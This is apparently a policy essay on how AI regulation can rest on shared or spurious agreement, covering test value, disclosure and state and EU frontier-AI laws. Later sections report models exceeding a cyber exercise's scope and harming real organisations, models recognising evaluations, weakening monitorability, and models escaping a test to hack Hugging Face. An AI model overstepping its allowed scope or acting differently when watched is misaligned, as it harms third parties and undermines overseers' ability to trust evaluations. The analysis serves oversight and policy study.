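The 2004 proposal is too narrow for AI policy in one respect. Because the alarmed party and the sceptic disagree about the chance of danger, their unanimity could not justify even the light rule. Society would adopt that rule anyway, because any weighted average of their estimates, 20% and 2%, is above the rule's 1% threshold. It would adopt the strict rule, which has a 10% threshold, only if the alarmed party's estimate got more than four ninths of the weight, and the theorem does not determine the weights.

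*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) later proposed a more permissive test. It accepts a unanimous preference if there is a belief that would lead everyone to that preference if they shared it, even if nobody actually holds it. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, and an investor thinks it has a 30% chance. The investor puts in $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit, and so expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they shared either estimate. The light rule passes this no-betting test because any shared credence above 1% would be enough, but the bet on test results fails it.

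The no-betting test has a loophole. Suppose someone points out that the tests might lead to a discovery that makes both parties much better off. If both were certain of that discovery, both would want the tests, so the bet passes even if both parties give the discovery zero probability. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and advises care in choosing which possibilities to consider.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) discusses a stricter condition adapted from the economists Billot and Qu. Each person evaluates the options using everyone's beliefs in turn, and society defers to their shared preference only if they still agree. The alarmed party would expect to gain 1 unit from the light rule using the sceptic's credence, and the sceptic would expect to gain 19 using the alarmed party's. In the bet, however, each party would expect to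 lose 7 units using the other's credence. This exchange test closes the loophole because it uses only beliefs that people actually hold, but someone has to find out what those beliefs are.

Even people with the same beliefs can reach a spurious agreement if those beliefs are vague. Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the chance of some event lies between 20% and 80%. Under a reform, Ann would gain 30 units if the event happens and lose 70 if it does not, and the reverse is true for Bob. Neither would say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would gain 10 units on average if the chance were 80%, and Bob would gain the same if it were 20%. But together they would lose 40 units whether or not the event happened. Legislators who agree only that an AI bill might be worth trying could be in the same position.

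### Complementary ignorance

People can also agree about probabilities and be wrong because each has only part of the evidence. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this complementary ignorance. In their example, someone draws a card from a deck with one joker. Alice privately learns that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob privately learns that it is not from a red one. Each now thinks there is a 96% chance that the card is not the joker, and both want to bet on that. But the card is neither black nor red, so it must be the joker.

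Deferring to unanimity only where beliefs agree does not help here, because Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities and want the same outcome. Averaging their probabilities does not help either, since both are 4%.

The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose it can help someone make a weapon if and only if its instructions work and its safety filter fails, and each has an independent 10% chance. One evaluator discovers that the instructions work, and another discovers that the filter fails. If they do not talk, both put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10% and might agree to release it. Together they have enough evidence to be certain that it is dangerous.

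In a similar example about balls drawn from an urn, Mongin shows that people can sometimes correct the error just by telling one another their probabilities, because each can work out what the others must have seen. This limits how much people should leave unsaid when they make an incompletely theorized agreement. Sunstein's argument from respect gives them a reason not to challenge one another's deepest convictions, but it doesn't justify withholding test results.

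Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, recommend separating values from beliefs. How much weight society should give each person's interests is an ethical question, while what society should believe depends on evidence, so they see no reason for one rule to settle both. Their method applies the Pareto principle only to choices where people with different beliefs assign nearly the same probabilities, such as bets on a roulette wheel. It determines how to combine people's values and leaves society's beliefs open. Legislators could similarly agree on how much they would pay to remove a known 1% risk of catastrophe, then ask separately how large the risk from AI is. The alarmed party and the sceptic would still disagree about that risk, but they would no longer mistake their disagreement for one about values.

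### Whether consent is enough

A defender of incompletely theorized agreements can reply that a democratic law needs people's consent, not a justification they all share. Mongin leaves room for this reply by distinguishing the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate with the people. A presidential candidate might win every vote even though some voters preferred a rival and voted strategically. The Pareto principle does not apply to this election, because the voters did not all prefer the winner, but the winner is still the legitimate president. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not serious enough to discredit it.

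If both parties vote for mandatory tests, the law is therefore legitimate even if their agreement is a bet, but their votes are poor evidence that the law will do any good. A minister who defended it only by saying that everyone wanted it would be making the mistake Mongin describes.

People may also value a fair way to settle a dispute, even if they lose. Suppose a settlement is worth 2 units to each party in the betting example, whatever the test results. At a shared credence of 50%, each would then expect to gain 1 unit instead of losing 1, so the agreement would pass the no-betting test. It would still fail the exchange test, because each party would expect to lose 5 units at the other's credence. People who accept the authority of courts and elections often reason this way, and a testing body that both sides trusted might be valuable for the same reason.

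Consent is a weaker defence when a law affects people who had no say in it. The duellists mainly risk their own lives, but two parties that bet on an AI law may impose the losses on people in other countries.

### Questions for the supporters of a bill

Parties to a bet have a reason to keep quiet about it. If one explained why it expected to win, the other might withdraw its support. An agreement to set a dispute aside, as Stix and Maas propose, could therefore conceal a bet. Legislators can look for one by asking supporters what they expect to happen, without asking them to defend their ultimate values:

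- **What do you expect this measure to lead to?** If one supporter expects tests to bring in licensing and another expects them to end all talk of licensing, they may be betting on the results.
- **Would you still support it if the other side's estimate were right?** A sceptic who would want incident reporting even more if AI turned out to be dangerous is not betting against the alarmed party.
- **Is there one estimate at which all of you would benefit?** In their paper on betting, Gilboa and colleagues suggest that financial regulators could ask this of institutions that want to make a large trade. Supporters of an AI bill could answer with a rough range.
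- **What do you know that the other supporters do not?** Two supporters who give the same estimate may have different evidence for it, and either might change their mind after hearing the other's.

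## Why people with different risk estimates may both want tests

The alarmed party and the sceptic would both like to release a safe model and hold back a dangerous one, so they are not hoping for opposite verdicts from a test. They disagree only about how likely the model is to be dangerous, and a test could give each of them useful evidence about that.

The value of information is how much better a person expects a decision to turn out if they gather evidence before making it. Evidence has value in this sense only if it could change what the person does, so a weather forecast is worth nothing to someone who will carry an umbrella whether or not rain is forecast.

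### One test and two estimates

Suppose that releasing a safe model gains 10 units, releasing a dangerous one loses 100, and holding a model back yields 0. If someone believes the model is dangerous with probability *p*, the expected value of release is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, about 9.1%. The alarmed party, who puts *p* at 20%, expects release to lose 12 units and would hold the model back. The sceptic, who puts it at 2%, expects a gain of 7.8 units and would release it.

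Now suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The alarmed party thinks there is a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance that the model is dangerous and gets flagged, and a 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% chance that it is safe and gets flagged. A flag would raise the party's estimate of the risk to 16/24, or 67%, and a pass would lower it to 4/76, or 5.3%, which is low enough for release. Releasing the model only if it passes has an expected value of 0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 3.2 units. Without the test, the alarmed party would hold the model back and get nothing, so the test is worth 3.2 units to it.

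A flag would raise the sceptic's risk estimate from 2% to 14%, which is enough for the sceptic to hold the model back. A pass would lower it to about 0.5%. Releasing the model only if it passes has an expected value of 0.882 × 10 − 0.004 × 100 = 8.42 units, which is 0.62 more than the sceptic expects from releasing it untested.

| Policy | Expected value for the alarmed party (20%) | Expected value for the sceptic (2%) |
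|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | −12 | 7.8 |
| Hold back without a test | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back if flagged, release if not | 3.2 | 8.42 |

Both parties prefer to follow the test result. The alarmed party can then release models it would otherwise have held back, and the sceptic might catch a dangerous model it would otherwise have released. Each would still prefer this policy after adopting the other's estimate, so the agreement passes the exchange test that the bet on test results failed.

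The test is worth nothing to people with more extreme estimates. Someone who puts the chance of danger below about 1.2% would release even a flagged model, and someone who puts it above about 31% would hold back even a model that passed. The test is worth most, about 6.4 units, to someone who puts the chance at 9.1% and cannot decide whether to release the model. Anyone as certain about a particular model as Yampolskiy and LeCun are about AI in general would gain nothing from this test.

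A less accurate test appeals to fewer people. A test that flagged 50% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones would change the decision only for people who put the risk between about 5.7% and 12.3%. The alarmed party and the sceptic would still revise their estimates, but neither would act differently, so neither should pay for the test.

### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who can use it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on many facts to one based only on knowing that a champion jockey will ride, when both may be correct given their evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931.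 Frank Ramsey had also proved a similar result in a note that went unpublished for decades.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. A person who decides without the evidence must take one option whatever the evidence would have shown. A person who looks first can take the best option for each possible result *r*. Writing P(*r*) for the probability of a result and EU(*a* | *r*) for the expected value of option *a* after that result, the theorem is:

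Σ P(*r*) × max EU(*a* | *r*) ≥ max Σ P(*r*) × EU(*a* | *r*)

The left side is the expected value of looking first, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. For each result, the best option is at least as good as the one a person would have chosen without seeing it, so the expected value of looking first is at least as high. The two sides are equal only if a single option would be best whatever the result.

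Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximize total income and can choose the best tax regime for each state separately will do at least as well as it would with any single regime for the whole country.

Good's theorem assumes that gathering the evidence takes no money or time, means giving up no other opportunities, and does not affect the events that determine whether an option succeeds. It also assumes that the person maximizes expected value, revises their credences by Bayes' rule, and expects to keep doing both. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz considers the general conclusion clearly false and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions.

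Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which a person has reason to avoid free evidence. The hand of an unmarked clock points to one of 60 positions, and a glance can only narrow this to three neighbouring ones. The person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Someone who doesn't look will buy neither. If the hand is at 53, someone who looks is left with 52, 53 and 54, and since two of these are even, they bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position. They cannot correct for this by choosing the middle of the three, because they cannot tell exactly which three positions remain.

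To the objection that people always know what evidence they have, Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, which is enough to show that Good's theorem is not a platitude. The case is too contrived to be a strong reason against testing AI models, but their advice on when to look is useful. They say it is rational to look before acting only when looking is a way to make the action depend on the answer to a question.

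### Why each side expects to persuade the other

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect evidence to raise or lower their own credence on average. The alarmed party, whose credence is 20%, thinks a test has a 24% chance of raising it to 67% and a 76% chance of lowering it to 5.3%, so its expected credence after the test is still 20%. But it can expect the test to shift the sceptic's credence on average.

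In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove that two people with different priors each expect evidence, on average, to move the other's credence closer to their own prior. In the example, the alarmed party puts the chance of a flag at 24%. A flag would raise the sceptic's credence from 2% to 14% and a pass would lower it to about 0.5%, so the alarmed party expects it to rise to about 3.7% on average. The sceptic puts the chance of a flag at only 11.4%, and expects the alarmed party's credence to fall from 20% to about 12.3% on average.

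The more accurate a test is, the further each party expects it to move the other's estimate. If a test never made a mistake, the alarmed party would expect the sceptic's estimate to average 20% afterwards, because it thinks there is a 20% chance that the test will prove the model dangerous. The sceptic would expect the alarmed party's estimate to average 2%.

Both also expect the test to narrow the gap between their risk estimates, which starts at 18 percentage points. The alarmed party expects it to shrink to about 16 points, and the sceptic expects about 10. If the test flags the model, the gap would instead widen to about 53 points, though both would then want to hold the model back.

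With only two possibilities, such as safe and dangerous, the theorem holds for any test whose accuracy both sides know. With three or more, such as harmless, harmful and catastrophic, it needs further assumptions. For any two of these possibilities, the same party must put relatively more weight on the worse one than the other party does. The test results must also be ordered, so that a more worrying result always favours a worse possibility over a milder one. A test might not qualify if it gave the same result for harmless and catastrophic models but a different one for harmful models.

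The theorem gives people a reason to support a test beyond making better decisions. Both sides can reasonably hope that the evidence will win over some of their opponents.

Kartik and colleagues also use this result to explain why more accurate tests may attract fewer volunteers. Suppose a company knows more about its product than buyers do and can choose whether to pay for a public test. Companies with good private news take the test. A company whose news is only just good enough benefits at first, because buyers assume it is typical of those that volunteer. But it expects the test to bring buyers' opinion down towards what it already knows, so the more accurate the test, the less the company gains. Developers of AI models might likewise volunteer for easy tests and avoid rigorous ones, which is a reason not to leave the choice of test to them.

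### How people expect others to respond to evidence

Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested the theorem in an online experiment with about 600 Americans. Participants estimated how likely various factual statements were to be true, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair. In the part that tested the theorem most directly, 202 of them then learned what probability a group of earlier participants had given a statement. They also learned that each member of the group had then received a hint from a source that was right either 65% or 90% of the time, but they did not see the hints. They then predicted the group's average belief after the hints, with a chance of a bonus for accuracy.

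Participants expected the group's belief to move towards their own if the two had started out different, as the theorem predicts, and to stay about the same on average if they had started out nearly the same. This was also true of politically charged statements, such as one about how much the United States spends on foreign aid.

But participants expected the 65% source to bring the group about 12 percentage points closer to their own view, and the 90% source only about 17 points. Bayes' rule implies a far bigger difference. If one person puts a statement at 20% and another at 70%, the first should expect the 65% source to lower the second's estimate by about 4 points and the 90% source to lower it by about 30. Participants expected a clear benefit from the better source only when the beliefs were more than 40 points apart, and they expected none on the political statements.

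The main reason was that participants underestimated how strongly others respond to evidence. When people's beliefs should have differed by 10 points under Bayes' rule, they actually differed by about 6, and participants predicted a difference of about 4. Even among people who had claimed to be certain, median confidence fell from 100% to 80% after a hint that contradicted them.

The experimenters knew the correct answer for each statement, and participants knew exactly how reliable each source was. Neither is true of most tests for dangerous AI, so the effects may differ in size there. Still, the experiment suggests that coalition members who support tests in the hope of persuading their opponents may see little reason to pay for good ones, even though a poor test could be useless for deciding what to do.

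### Costs and side effects

The sceptic in the example would accept a loss of at most 0.62 units to run the test, while the alarmed party would accept up to 3.2. Both would therefore want the test if the loss were below 0.62 units. If the test delayed a useful model enough to lose 1 unit, the sceptic would rather release the model without it, while the alarmed party would still want the test.

Tests can also do damage. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

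UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It was ready to resume most of its testing by the start of October. A test that could itself do harm fails Good's condition that gathering evidence must not change the outcome. It may still be worth running, but its supporters have to take that risk into account.

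### Disputed accuracy

So far both parties have accepted that the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose the sceptic instead thinks it flags 30% of safe models. A flag would then raise the sceptic's credence only from 2% to about 5%, and the sceptic would release the model anyway. Suppose the alarmed party thinks dangerous models often behave well under test, so the test catches only 40% of them. After a pass, the alarmed party would still put the chance of danger at about 14% and hold the model back. Both would then consider the test worthless, and they would disagree about whether to release the model whatever the result.

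The alarmed party's suspicion has some support. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release and examines how easily a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the first model's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. The researchers found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

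One difficulty is that models may recognize a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the suspicion improved the model's behaviour, but it does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though nobody knows how much weaker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's models as of mid-July, lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

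Rapid progress makes accuracy harder to establish. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, say that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on the risk that models act against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would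 detect a higher risk.

That last doubt matters most for anyone hoping that evidence will bring the two sides together. If an assessment would come out the same whether the risk was high or low, a reassuring result should not change anyone's mind. The review was also brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so it is better evidence about the quality of the argument than about the models.

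In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of METR's own tests and because nobody had reported a model automating research in an important field. Anthropic and METR thus agreed on the conclusion but not on the grounds for it. This was enough to judge the models then in use, but it left them without an agreed method for judging the next ones.

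### Selective disclosure

Test results are also misleading if developers publish only the favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs the test five times and publishes only one pass. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model will pass at least once 67% of the time, and a safe one almost always will. An alarmed reader who assumes the developer ran the test only once will lower their credence that the model is dangerous from 20% to 5.3% and support release, while one who knows about all five runs will lower it only to about 14% and remain opposed.

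Evidence about frontier models reaches the public through several filters, not all of which favour the developer. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but removed nothing. Still, when a company holds such a veto, readers cannot tell from the published reviews whether it has ever suppressed one.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends keeping some evidence private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company says it has instead begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's so that the team can publish its own conclusions. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying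 it could help other developers move faster.

METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. This is much better than silent selection because readers know that something is missing, although they still cannot examine it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a reader who trusts METR's honesty may still wonder whether they would have interpreted it the same way. An alarmed party and a sceptic who both trust the evaluator can treat its verdict as a test result. If only one of them trusts the evaluator, the verdict will probably leave them about as far apart as before.

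### Results that do not bind

In the example, both parties gain because whoever decides on the release follows the test. But a developer that shares the sceptic's estimate, is free to ignore a flag, and has promised investors a release by a certain date might release the model whatever the result. The alarmed party would then expect to lose 12 units, as it would without the test. A rule that made the developer hold back flagged models would improve the alarmed party's expectation by 15.2 units, from −12 to 3.2, and the sceptic's by 0.62.

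Someone has to decide when a test result triggers a binding rule. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is serious, so two evaluators can agree that the risk is low but disagree about whether to act yet.

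It helps to decide what a test result will lead to before running the test. People who are alarmed about AI risk and people who are sceptical of it can agree to hold back any model the test flags, because each side expects to benefit. If they wait for the result, a developer whose finished product is flagged has a strong motive to find fault with the test.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Waiting for more evidence before regulating AI can allow a catastrophe in the meantime, so Good's theorem alone does not justify waiting. In the earlier example, a precaution costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real, but a real danger has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe during that year. The alarmed party's expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 11 units, so it would rather take the precaution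 now for 10. If that chance were only 25%, the expected loss would be 6.5 units and the alarmed party would wait too.

The sceptic would wait in either case. At 50%, waiting costs the sceptic 1.1 units, compared with 10 for the precaution and 2 for never taking it. The two parties may therefore disagree about waiting even if they fully trust the research. Both would accept a temporary precaution that prevented the catastrophe during the year, as long as it cost less than 0.9 units.

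Waiting also produces no evidence by itself. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may build from rules about the process they follow, such as documenting risks and letting outsiders assess them. They favour starting with process rules that help governments identify risks. They also argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because harms that are easy to measure or have happened before attract more study. Someone who simply waits for evidence may therefore learn much more about familiar harms than about unprecedented ones.

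Bommasani and colleagues recommend much the same measures in their *Science* article. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more, and protect independent researchers who examine models. Casper and colleagues are more worried about delay, but both groups support measures that produce evidence. People on each side of the dispute over risk have reason to expect the results to support their view.

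Such measures leave open how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model. In the example, that depends on the stakes. After a flag, the sceptic puts the chance that the model is dangerous at only 14%, but still wants to hold it back because releasing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. A regulator who had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would have to allow this one, and even one with a 40% chance of being dangerous, at an expected loss of 34 units. The sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence before a restriction, but requiring proof would be too strict.

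## Transparency rules and incident reporting

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A few weeks later they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) together in TIME. It proposes that developers tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, and that they publish both the goals and principles they train models to follow and their safety cases, which are arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases. It also proposes legal protection for employees who report violations or extreme risks.

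Ball and Kokotajlo share a low-level reason for these measures, which is that the public cannot deliberate about a technology that a few companies develop in private. They warn that an uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when action is needed. Since both want to avoid both mistakes, their agreement does not depend on what disclosure will reveal.

They also predicted that transparency rules would win wider support than other regulation because they can do less damage. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier models, and the European Union's rules have taken effect, so there is now some evidence on that prediction.

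### Why different groups want disclosure and reports

People worried about catastrophe want to see companies' plans for controlling their models while there is still time to object. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses developers' safety work, points out that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the level of security it would need if very powerful AI arrived by 2026, as its chief executive predicted. Outsiders can make such criticisms only if they know a company's plans. People worried about catastrophe want incident reports mainly for early warnings, including near misses.

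People worried about present harms want to know what goes into a model and whom it hurts. In their 2023 statement, Gebru and her co-authors asked for mandatory disclosure of training data and model architectures. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists accountability and early detection of risks among the aims of incident reporting for high-risk systems, which include AI used to decide who gets a loan.

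Sceptics can support the same measures to find out whether stricter ones are needed. After his veto, Newsom convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended that the state "trust but verify". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law that followed as a way to build an evidence base without freezing the technology. If companies reported honestly and disclosed few incidents over several years, sceptics would have a good argument against stricter rules.

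National security officials want to know early about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of the largest models to notify the federal government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the Institute for Security and Technology's website, mentions both dangers and systems that act autonomously or against their developers' intentions. These dangers are a stronger reason to tell the government than to tell everyone, since adversaries can also read public reports.

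Companies have public and private reasons to support transparency rules. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* acknowledges that people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and recommends disclosure to give policymakers evidence. It adds that one catastrophic failure could halt progress for decades, which gives each developer an interest in its competitors' safety. A company that already publishes its safety plans also has a commercial reason to want a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

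### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

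SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

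Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

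New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed those changes in March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office, funded by large developers, that administers the law and may consider further reporting requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with Illinois's law, which also covers safety frameworks and incident reporting.

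The EU AI Act applies more widely. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A code of practice gives the details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the code is voluntary but that the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance.

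| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework, and risk summaries for each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Training-data summary, and safety summaries where needed to reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
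| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's preamble shows how a legislature can accommodate people who support a bill for different reasons. It mentions consumer protection, competition, public trust and the government's ability to respond to emergencies. Its only statement on catastrophe is that "there is concern" about what advanced AI could do, which a legislator who thinks the concern is exaggerated can still vote for.

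### Which companies and which harms

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. California and New York partly take this approach by combining revenue and computing power thresholds. Under these laws, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models yet have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. It would have to report critical incidents, but neither law sets a fine for a smaller developer that fails to do so.

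People worried about burdens on start-ups will see exempting smaller companies as the purpose of the revenue threshold, but people worried about catastrophe will see it as a serious flaw, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous later and that this might require another law.

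People disagree more sharply about what counts as an incident. The alarmed party, the advocate and the sceptic could all have supported a bill that left "serious incidents" undefined, but California and New York defined the term. Their list is short, as the sceptic wanted. It covers the kind of danger that worries the alarmed party, but excludes many of the near misses that party would want to know about. It also omits racial discrimination, which the advocate wanted companies to report.

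The EU's definition of a serious incident includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a system built on a general-purpose model could count. The code of practice aims to protect health, safety, democracy and the environment, and to support innovation. The advocate therefore has more reason to support the European rules than the American ones.

### Who sees the information

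California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws, though California will start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027 and New York in 2028. In the EU, too, incident reports go to regulators. Limiting public access suits officials who worry about helping attackers, but it does little for people who want the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to learn of major new capabilities while a model was still in development, but would have let the developer remain anonymous. SB 53 requires a public risk summary only when a developer releases a model, and it keeps developers' reports about internal use confidential. A company could therefore use a very capable model for months to speed up its own research without telling the public what the model can do.

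Some people who expect rapid progress want to go much further. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, published in 2026, discusses who should see developers' algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to their data centres, partly so that the United States and China could verify an agreement without trusting each other. *Total research transparency would be nice* criticises the current need for outside evaluators to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. A sceptic who accepted a yearly safety framework has no obvious reason to accept these further demands.

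Whistleblowers are another source of information. Ball and Kokotajlo agreed that the protections in the last version of SB 1047 were close to ideal. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility to these employees. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's older law, which protects employees who report violations but does not clearly cover reports of dangers that break no rule. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections.

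### Outside checks and federal law

A "trust but verify" policy needs someone to do the verifying, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires outside audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York also dropped its audit requirement. A developer in either state can comply by disclosing that no outside evaluator took part.

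Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The title suggests another disagreement, over whether the law should apply nationally. People can accept a modest law as one state's first step but oppose the same text as a national standard if it would stop other states from doing more, so their support for SB 53's rules may depend on whether those rules are a minimum or a maximum.

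SB 53 and the RAISE Act each let the state agency accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, though New York still wants copies of the reports. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after President Trump issued an order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. However, by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law that replaced these state rules.

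### Evidence from 2026

SB 53's definition of an incident failed to cover an early case, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the definitions above, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model also deceived its developer in the required way. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

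OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) and wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). An incident can thus lead a former opponent to support a rule, though OpenAI also had its reputation to consider.

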